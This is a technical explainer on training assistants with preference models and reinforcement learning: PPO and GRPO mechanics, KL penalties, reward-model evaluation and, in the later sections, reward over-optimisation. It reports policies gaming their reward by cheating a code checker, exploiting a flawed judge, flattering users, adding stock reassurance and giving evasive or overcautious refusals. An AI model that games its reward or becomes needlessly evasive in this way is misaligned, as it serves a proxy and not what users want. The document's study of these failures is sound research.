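Many items rarely applied to the prompts in the experiments, so the researchers kept active only the 89 whose scores varied enough to be informative or that they planned to adjust. They used three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and each model graded and ranked the responses for its own experiments. To rank the responses, the model read the whole constitution, picked the best response, and then picked again from the rest until none remained. The researchers fitted the weights with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.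 Under this model, a response's chance of being picked at each step is proportional to e raised to its reward.

As a check, they compared the resulting rankings with those of five existing reward models. On prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, the rubric reward for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the existing models about as well as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was weaker for GPT-OSS and on the other tasks.

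Gaebler and colleagues used their reward to select data for supervised fine-tuning, not for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they had a fixed pool of responses written to differ in the relevant behaviours, and they fine-tuned on the response with the highest reward. Changing a weight in the reward changed which responses were selected.

They first adjusted the weights on political argument. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount moved all three models' answers to the right, including on seven political topics left out of training. These adjustments could move Gemma and Qwen across the whole range of political lean that the researchers found in other current models. Raising the weight on four helpfulness items made responses more helpful but also more harmful, so changing the weight shifts the balance between helpfulness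 and harm without removing the trade-off. The two adjustments were mostly independent, although more weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative versions more liberal. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, though some models scored below their untrained versions.

The fitted weights also showed that Gemma's rankings had favoured sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. The weight on sycophancy was positive in Gemma's reward, near zero in Qwen's and negative in GPT-OSS's. An ordinary preference model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned the same tendency without any sign of it. The researchers added a penalty for sycophancy, which substantially reduced how much the models' ratings of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it. The reduction also held for written arguments, which were not in the training data.

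In the last experiment, a model recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and one mostly by men, to a person with a female or male name. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels by flipping a growing share of the preferences towards the stereotypical choice. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations, while policies trained with the rubric reward changed little. The rubric can measure whether a response treats men and women differently, but no item records which job suits which gender, so the reward can barely express the stereotype. However, the comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The researchers fitted its weights to the corrupted job preferences together with clean rankings from the three other tasks, but fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on the corrupted job preferences alone.

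The method also takes a lot of compute. Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million item grades, whereas a preference model scores a response in one step. A fixed pool of responses offers little chance to exploit a badly worded item, because the policy cannot search for new responses that do so. Reinforcement learning allows that search, and Gaebler and colleagues leave open how the reward would hold up under it.

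### Held-out comparisons and benchmarks

A developer cannot judge an ordinary preference model by reading its weights, so they have to test the scores it gives. The first test is accuracy on comparisons held out of training, which is how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Comparisons with the same or nearly the same prompt should all go in the training set or all be held out. Otherwise, the model can reach high accuracy by recognising prompts from training.

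The preference model's accuracy should be compared with the highest accuracy possible on the held-out labels. On pairs like A and B, where the judge favours A with a probability of 0.61, even a perfect preference model would match a single sampled verdict only 61 per cent of the time. Held-out labels from the same judge also share the training data's systematic errors, so the model needs to be tested on the human-labelled pairs from the earlier checks too. Overall accuracy can hide a weakness in the smaller part of the data, which is another reason to report helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

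Public benchmarks test more general abilities. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The sixth includes requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. It should also not strongly prefer one right answer to another, such as red to green, because reinforcement learning would then teach the policy to favour that answer for no reason.

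The best model that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5, so a small specialised model can outscore a much larger general one.

It is less certain how well a benchmark score predicts the trained policy's performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate well with results when a developer uses the reward model to choose the best of several responses, and are a helpful but weaker guide to results after reinforcement learning. They found that performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy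 came from different families of base model, whatever the reward model's score. A benchmark also reflects a particular standard for good responses, so a preference model that has correctly learned an unusual constitution may score lower on it.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

The most direct test before reinforcement learning is best-of-*n* sampling. The developer draws *n* responses to each prompt from the starting policy, keeps the one the preference model scores highest, and asks people or a trusted judge to compare it with a randomly drawn response. This needs no training, takes little compute, and gives a preview of which qualities earn a high score.

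In the wifi example, 40 per cent of the starting policy's responses are like A. With *n* = 4, the winner resembles A whenever at least one of the four does, which is 87 per cent of the time. If people prefer the winners, the scores are useful at least this close to the starting policy. Increasing *n* and reading the winners can reveal whether the preference model favours long responses or a stock phrase before the policy has learned to produce them.

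Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the preference model's scores are, and not only on their order, as best-of-n does. If the model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues measure the variance of the scores among the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

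For the wifi request, with the same starting policy and scores of 1.3 for A, 0.85 for B and −2.1 for C, the variance is 0.94, nearly all of it from C. Once the policy has stopped recommending hacking apps, the variance falls to 0.05, and the policy will learn much more slowly to prefer the refusal that explains itself over the curt one.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixes of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons between other models' responses. They made a sixth by moving the strong model's scores closer together but keeping their order. The table shows the sixth model and three of the first five, after the researchers put all the scores on the same scale.

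| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy's true quality more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. The exact values matter little because they come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy becomes more important in longer runs, where true quality stopped improving sooner under the imperfect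 reward models and could then decline.

The first and third rows of the table support the 2022 decision to draw pairs from the starting policy. A team that measured accuracy only on other models' responses would have picked the reward model trained on none of the policy's pairs, which was the least accurate of the five on the policy's own responses. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model varied by policy.

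To run this test, a developer samples perhaps ten responses to each of several hundred training prompts and compares the spread of scores within each prompt with the spread across all prompts. The developer has to fix the scale of the scores first, because doubling every score quadruples the variance without adding any information. Clamping shrinks the gaps between scores, but rescaling can largely undo that. The policy will learn little from prompts where all ten responses get almost the same score.

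### Values inherited from the base model

Two preference models can do equally well on all these tests and still favour different answers, because each inherits tendencies from the language model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

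The pattern held across the ten models with 54 variants of the question and standard word lists from psychology. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The effect was moderate. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words, even before instruction tuning.

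The researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards relationships even more than Gemma's did, and still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve part of the original language model.

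One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have little effect on how a model scores refusals. The 2022 dataset, with about 318,000 comparisons, was also well above the 100,000 mark. But the 100,000 figure applies to two base models, two kinds of value and general-purpose preference data. Comparisons about hacking and insults may do little to change a model's preferences on other subjects, where the base model's leanings are likely to persist.

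In the 2022 procedure, the policy and the preference model came from the same series of models, so both could start with the same leaning. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't protect against this. Using a different family for the preference model might expose the leaning, but Malik and colleagues' evidence suggests it could also make reinforcement learning work worse. A developer can get some of the benefit by fitting a second preference model to the same comparisons, starting from a different base model, and using it only for testing. Responses that the two models score very differently are worth examining, and refitting the first model with a new random seed shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

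## Running reinforcement learning against the preference model

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write responses that the preference model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the reference policy. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

expected score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the price of moving away.

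### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution. Let r(y) be the score of response y, ref(y) its probability under the reference policy and π(y) its probability under the policy in training. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the score in the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel:

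objective = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* is the optimum.

For a worked example, take a starting policy that always refuses the wifi request, in one of three ways. The numbers are illustrative.

| | One-sentence refusal | Refusal that explains the legal risk | Refusal that also suggests a guest password | Expected score | KL (nats) |
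|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, 0.2 × e = 0.54 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the third row. Halving β squares each multiplier, so the probability of the best response rises from 37 to 71 per cent.

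β works as an exchange rate between score and drift. Moving from the third row to the fourth gains 0.60 points of score for 0.88 nats, or about 0.69 points per nat, which lies between the two values of β.

The solution also shows that training can't raise the probability of a response above zero if its reference probability is zero, however high its score. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the solution, which is convenient because the comparisons don't determine that constant. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

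No program can compute this optimum for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls the calculation intractable. Training algorithms instead sample some responses, score them and change the policy a little at a time.

### One step of PPO

Bai and colleagues reused the reinforcement learning settings from their earlier RLHF work, which used proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

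1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the program records the probability of every token.
2. The preference model scores each response. The program then subtracts β times the log ratio, which is the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. With a score of 1, a log ratio of 0.2 and β = 0.5, the reward is 0.9.
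3. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward from the text so far. The advantage is the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. If the prediction was 0.4, the advantage is 0.5, so the response did better than expected. (Full implementations calculate an advantage for each token.)
4. The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. PPO clips this change, commonly at 20 per cent. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it, the policy gains nothing by raising it above 0.12, or by lowering it below 0.08 if the advantage was negative. The value function also trains on the new rewards.
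5. The program averages the log ratios, which estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy, and logs the result next to the average score.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch. Because the next batch starts from the updated policy, many small updates can still add up to a large change, and only the KL penalty penalizes the total distance from the starting model.

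### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value function. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the average score of the group replaces the prediction:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy gives four responses to the wifi request: two one-sentence refusals, one refusal that explains the legal risk, and one that explains the risk and suggests a guest password. Their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so their advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. The refusal that only explains the risk becomes slightly more likely because its score is above the current average. Once the average passes 1, the same response will have a negative advantage and become less likely.

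All the tokens in a response share its advantage, and the update uses the same clipping as PPO. The KL penalty is usually a separate term, added after the advantages are computed. The original formula averages over the tokens within each response, then over responses. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged over all tokens instead, because the original formula favours longer responses.

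A small run can use about 128,000 responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, with 128 responses per batch, eight responses per prompt, a temperature of 1 and clipping at 20 per cent. A language model scored the responses directly in those runs, but the rest of the loop is the same with a preference model.

### Which algorithms developers use in 2026

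GRPO and its variants are now standard, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). A large part of the reason is that GRPO doesn't need a value function. PPO has to store and train one alongside the policy, and the value function must predict the final score from an unfinished response, which is difficult. GRPO gets its baseline from extra samples instead. Li and colleagues also attribute GRPO's popularity to its simplicity and stability.

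For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's engineers sampled 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per step. All 2,048 responses went into a single update, so the policy had not changed since generating them and clipping had little effect. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), they used an asynchronous version, in which sampling and training run at the same time. DeepSeek used GRPO to train the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

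Most of the variants change one part of the formula. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and that DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. DAPO also drops the KL penalty. GSPO clips whole responses instead of single tokens, which makes training more stable according to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026).

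*Ring-Zero* (2026) compared four algorithms from the same starting model, with the same data and learning rate. CISPO raised the reward fastest and was the least stable, followed on both measures by DAPO and then GRPO. GSPO avoided the collapse in variety that affected the faster methods, but gave the model little incentive to reason at greater length. These runs taught a model to reason from scratch, where speed matters a great deal. For a policy that already gives decent refusals, the slower, steadier algorithms look like the better default.

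Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, with a value function as the baseline, because it was simpler than PPO and still worked on their tasks.

The source of the reward has changed more than the algorithm. DeepSeek now has its policy judge each response by reasoning about it under a rubric, instead of using a preference model that outputs a single score. Nvidia also uses a reasoning judge for RLHF, arguing that such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to exploit. Preference models remain in use for open-ended requests that no program can check.

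### The starting checkpoint and the prompts

In 2022, Bai and colleagues started reinforcement learning for their constitutional policies from the supervised model. They started the RLHF policies they trained for comparison directly from pretrained models, because reinforcement learning had improved earlier policies so much that an intermediate stage added little. The two sets of training curves therefore begin at different points.

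The starting policy matters in GRPO because a response can gain probability only when it appears in a group. The refusal that suggests a guest password has a probability of 10 per cent, so it appears at least once in 34 per cent of groups of four and 81 per cent of groups of sixteen. A response with a probability of one in a thousand appears in fewer than 2 per cent of groups of sixteen. Larger groups help with responses like the refusal, but the much rarer response needs more supervised training.

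The 2022 runs used 673,973 red-teaming prompts and 609,596 helpfulness prompts, including the extra prompts that a model generated for this stage. People wrote only 14 per cent of the total and 6 per cent of the red-teaming prompts. Every run used the same prompts, so differences between the trained policies can't be due to the prompts.

The developer chooses this split separately from the mix of comparisons used to train the preference model, and the split determines how much the policy trains on each kind of request. With the 2022 mix, more than half of the policy's updates come from red-teaming prompts, a far larger share than most real users would send. If the assistant becomes too cautious with ordinary questions, the developer can adjust the prompt mix without changing the preference model.

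For two of their three tasks, Lee and colleagues simply reused the prompts from the preference data. Nvidia measured the rewards on candidate prompts before training Nemotron 3 Ultra. Such measurements can identify prompts where all the responses score alike.

### What dividing by the spread does to the scores

Suppose a different preference model multiplies every score by a positive number *s* and adds a constant *c*. The group mean becomes *s* × mean + *c*, and the standard deviation becomes *s* × standard deviation. The new advantage is

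(*s* × score + *c* − *s* × mean − *c*) / (*s* × standard deviation) = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Both *s* and *c* disappear, so GRPO makes the same update whether the preference model's scores are far apart or close together.

Label clamping may have worked in 2022 by narrowing the gaps between scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes that narrowing. Suppose clamping reduced every gap to a fifth, so that the group of four scored 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Without the division, the optimal probabilities at β = 0.5 would be 0.57, 0.24 and 0.18, much closer to the reference policy than the earlier 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. With the division, the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51, the same as without clamping.

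Clamping shrinks large gaps more than small ones. Dividing by the spread removes the overall reduction in scale but not this uneven shrinking.

It also matters where the KL penalty is applied. In the PPO step above, the program subtracts the penalty from the score first, so any later rescaling affects both equally. GRPO divides only the scores, so the penalty keeps its full size while the scores are rescaled. Clamping may therefore restrain a PPO policy but do much less to restrain a GRPO policy trained with the same preference model.

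The clearest evidence for the cancellation comes from a different kind of task, in Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026). Wang trained agents on household tasks in a text game and added a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the rewards differed mainly because of the bonus, and the division inflated those differences. When Wang varied the size of the bonus tenfold, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend. Every agent learned to predict well but completed at most 1 per cent of its tasks. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

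The division is also done separately for each prompt. If four poems score 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, their advantages are the same as those of the four refusals, although the differences between the poems' scores may be only noise in the preference model. With two responses per prompt, the advantages are always +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that they then depend only on the sign of the gap between the two scores.

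Li and colleagues tested the division with a Bradley–Terry reward model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses to each.

| | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Win rate on creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers to the same prompt | 2.08 | 2.28 |

They explain the difference by treating each score as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the spread of a prompt's scores gives every prompt the same total influence, including prompts where most of the spread is noise. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly proves that as the true spread for a prompt shrinks, the minimum noise in its normalised update grows in inverse proportion to the variance.

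*AlphaBet* (2026) reports a result closer to the extreme responses that clamping was meant to prevent. The researchers trained a model to give probabilities for future events, with and without the division. Dividing made the forecasts overconfident but barely changed how often the model picked the right outcome. None of these experiments used clamped preference labels, so the claim that GRPO cancels the effect of clamping is still a derivation with indirect support.

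*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing as a way to adapt the size of the update to each prompt. It also describes a compromise that subtracts each group's mean but divides by the spread of all the scores in the batch. This seems safer for a noisy preference model, because poems whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point then have little influence. But it still removes the overall scale, so a developer who wants clamping to keep its full effect should divide by a constant chosen before the labels are clamped, or not divide at all.

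### The size of β

A value of β from another run means little without the scale of that run's scores. For Bradley–Terry scores that haven't been rescaled, β = 1 is a natural reference point, because the optimal policy then multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by the judge's odds. If the judge prefers one refusal to another with probability 0.60, the odds of the preferred refusal rise by a factor of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so if the two refusals started out equally likely, the policy would almost always choose the preferred one over the other.

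Developers often choose much smaller values of β. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) describes a GRPO run with β = 0.01, groups of eight and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With these settings, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, and dividing by the spread of rewards within each group weakens the penalty further. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore limit the policy's movement far more than the penalty does. Such a weak penalty is reasonable when a program checks the answers but riskier when the reward is a learned score, though a larger β might not prevent over-optimisation.

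Liu and colleagues warn that tuning the penalty can substantially change the final behaviour. Developers can run short trials with several values of β and compare the policies at the same KL divergence, reading their responses as well as their scores. They have to choose β again whenever the preference model, the labels or the normalisation changes.

### Adding rewards that a program can check

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, and usually gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. No program can do this for the wifi request, so the simplest arrangement is to give each prompt the kind of reward that suits it. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on mathematics, code, safety and chat in one stage. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards is useful in such a mix, because it gives prompts similar influence even if their rewards have very different ranges.

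Other developers train on different tasks separately. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), Nvidia used a reasoning judge in an RLHF stage and GRPO on tasks for software agents. DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each domain, then trained a single model on its own responses to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists.

Some responses need both rewards. A solution to a mathematics problem, for example, should be correct and clearly explained. The table below shows four illustrative answers to one such problem. The last column is the preference score, mapped to between 0 and 1 by the logistic function, multiplied by correctness.

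| Answer | Correct | Preference score | Sum | Normalised separately, then added | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but blunt | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Right and clear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Wrong but clear | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong and beautifully written | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 |

With the plain sum, the beautifully written wrong answer gets a much higher reward, and the policy would learn to favour style over correctness. This happened in practice when *FLOORA* (2026) trained a small model to design buildings, using a preference model and checks on geometry and function. Without normalisation, the preference score grew much larger than the other rewards, and the designs did substantially worse on both checks. Moderate normalisation fixed this in all three training runs.

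Normalising each reward within the group before adding them narrows the wrong answer's lead. *GDPO* (2026) proposes this method and tests it on small models that call software tools and are rewarded for correct calls and correct format. Average accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent under ordinary GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent. Models trained using GRPO without the division never learned the format, so the advice to drop the division for a noisy preference score does not apply to every mixture of rewards. The closest match to a preference score plus a check comes from image generation, where *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that training on either reward alone made the other worse, while normalising them separately and adding them improved both.

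In the example, only multiplying the two rewards puts both correct answers ahead. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding a checkable reward to a learned score based on human demonstrations with multiplying the two. The choice hardly mattered for fixing bugs, but it mattered a great deal on a second programming task, where the model could easily cheat the checker. Adding them still gave cheating solutions some reward, while multiplying them cut the reward to zero once the learned score detected the cheating. Multiplying has a drawback on hard problems, however, because if no answer in the group is correct, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the preference score.

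## How over-optimisation happens and how it is measured

The reward in reinforcement learning is an indirect measure of how people want an assistant to behave. The written principles express part of what the people who wrote them want. The judge interprets those principles, the preference model predicts the judge's choices, and the policy learns to raise the preference model's score. Each step can misrepresent the one before it, so a response can score well without being what the writers wanted.

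Suppose the policy starts to answer the wifi request with a lecture that calls the user a thief. The flaw could lie at any link:

- The principles may reward moral seriousness without mentioning courtesy. The lecture then wins even though the judge and the preference model both work correctly.
- The principles may ask for courtesy, but the judge may mistake sternness for moral seriousness.
- The judge may reject every lecture it sees, but if the comparisons included very few, the preference model may score a lecture highly because it resembles a good refusal that explains the law.

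The policy behaves the same way in each case, but more comparisons from the same judge would help only if the preference model is at fault. A policy can also exploit a judge with no preference model in between. This happened in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) with a judge that the researchers had built to accept every maths answer that had no box around it.

A judge's systematic errors can also grow during training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a judge's tendency to reject certain good answers can become a fixed rule in the policy.

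### How a rare response takes over

A flaw in the score may have no visible effect until later in training. Suppose the starting policy answers the wifi request with a one-sentence refusal, a refusal that explains the legal risk, or the harsh lecture, which it gives once in a thousand times. The preference model scores these three responses 0, 1 and 2, while the authors would score them 0, 1 and −1. The table applies the formula for the optimal policy to these illustrative numbers to show what happens as the developer weakens the KL penalty.

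| KL penalty coefficient | One-sentence refusal | Explained refusal | Lecture | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.641 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.890 | 0.063 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.724 | 0.269 | 1.90 | 1.26 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 6.71 | 1.98 | −0.96 |

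At first, nearly all the gain comes from replacing one-sentence refusals with explained ones, which raises both measures. Once few one-sentence refusals are left, the policy can raise its score much further only by lecturing. A best-of-4 test on the starting policy would have turned up a lecture in only one group in 250.

Researchers disagree about when to call this reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the term if the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls between two points in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies it only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. If training passed through the policies in the table in order, the one at 0.2 would count under the first definition but not the second, because its gold reward of 0.45 is still above the starting policy's 0.40. A developer who compared only the final policy with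 the starting one would call that run a success and miss the better policy from earlier in training.

Some risk of over-optimisation is almost unavoidable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that almost no useful proxy meets this condition when a policy can assign any probabilities to its responses. Developers therefore need to know how far they can optimise a particular score before quality falls.

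### The symptoms in the 2022 models

When Anthropic's team trained its 2022 policies for too long, some answered harmful prompts too harshly. Others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to red-teaming prompts. When one policy was asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said the idea was false and deeply harmful, then told the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were.

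A judge that compares two responses to one prompt may reasonably prefer the one with a kind closing sentence. The comparison doesn't show that the policy adds the same sentence to every response, so it does little to train the preference model to penalise repetition. The harshness probably came at least partly from the principles that the team later rewrote. The team did not publish how often either symptom occurred or at what KL divergence it began. The policy that Kundu and colleagues over-trained on "good for humanity" comparisons drifted in a similar way.

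Over-optimisation also happens with human labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's earlier work, reports that many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Evasive replies were probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and they are much easier to learn than helpful ones. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were still well within their range. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

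### Measuring true quality during training

Because the proxy reward keeps rising, measuring the decline requires a second opinion on the same responses.

People can measure over-optimisation by judging the policy's outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a series of policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how far each was optimised, and had people compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

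Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect at many points in training, so Anthropic's researchers also tried a cheaper way to measure over-optimisation in their human-feedback work. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, used one as the reward and scored the policy's responses with the other. The two models' scores were similar early in training, but later the second model's were lower. The scores diverged less when the preference models were larger. The researchers warn that the two models may share weaknesses, in which case both would give a bad response a high score.

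### The laws of Gao and colleagues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation precisely by replacing the human labellers with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held out 10 per cent of these comparisons and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers make the gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

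Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The square root is a natural choice because, for a small change to the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change. Anthropic's researchers had already observed that the proxy reward rises roughly linearly with *d*.

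For best-of-*n* sampling, the researchers calculated the KL divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. This gives 0.64 nats for *n* = 4 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be lower. For example, if a policy always gives the same refusal, choosing the best of 1,000 copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

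The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-*n*: gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs.

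The best place to stop optimising is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which a developer reaches by choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The gold reward falls back to its starting value at *d* = 5.

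For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β. It is zero at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward peaks at β*d*. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = e², or 7.4, which corresponds to about 55 nats and a gold reward of 1.48. The gain falls to zero at *d* = e³, which corresponds to about 400 nats, so the decline is slower than for best-of-*n*.

The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the fitted coefficients. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from 55 nats to 106, so a developer who fits the curve to the early part of a run could badly misjudge when to stop. The formula also has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold near the start of training.

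The best-of-*n* law passed a stronger test than the reinforcement learning law. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* law using data up to *n* = 1,000, then ran an experiment with *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the law predicted the result well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the law to the early part of their curves and checked it against the rest.

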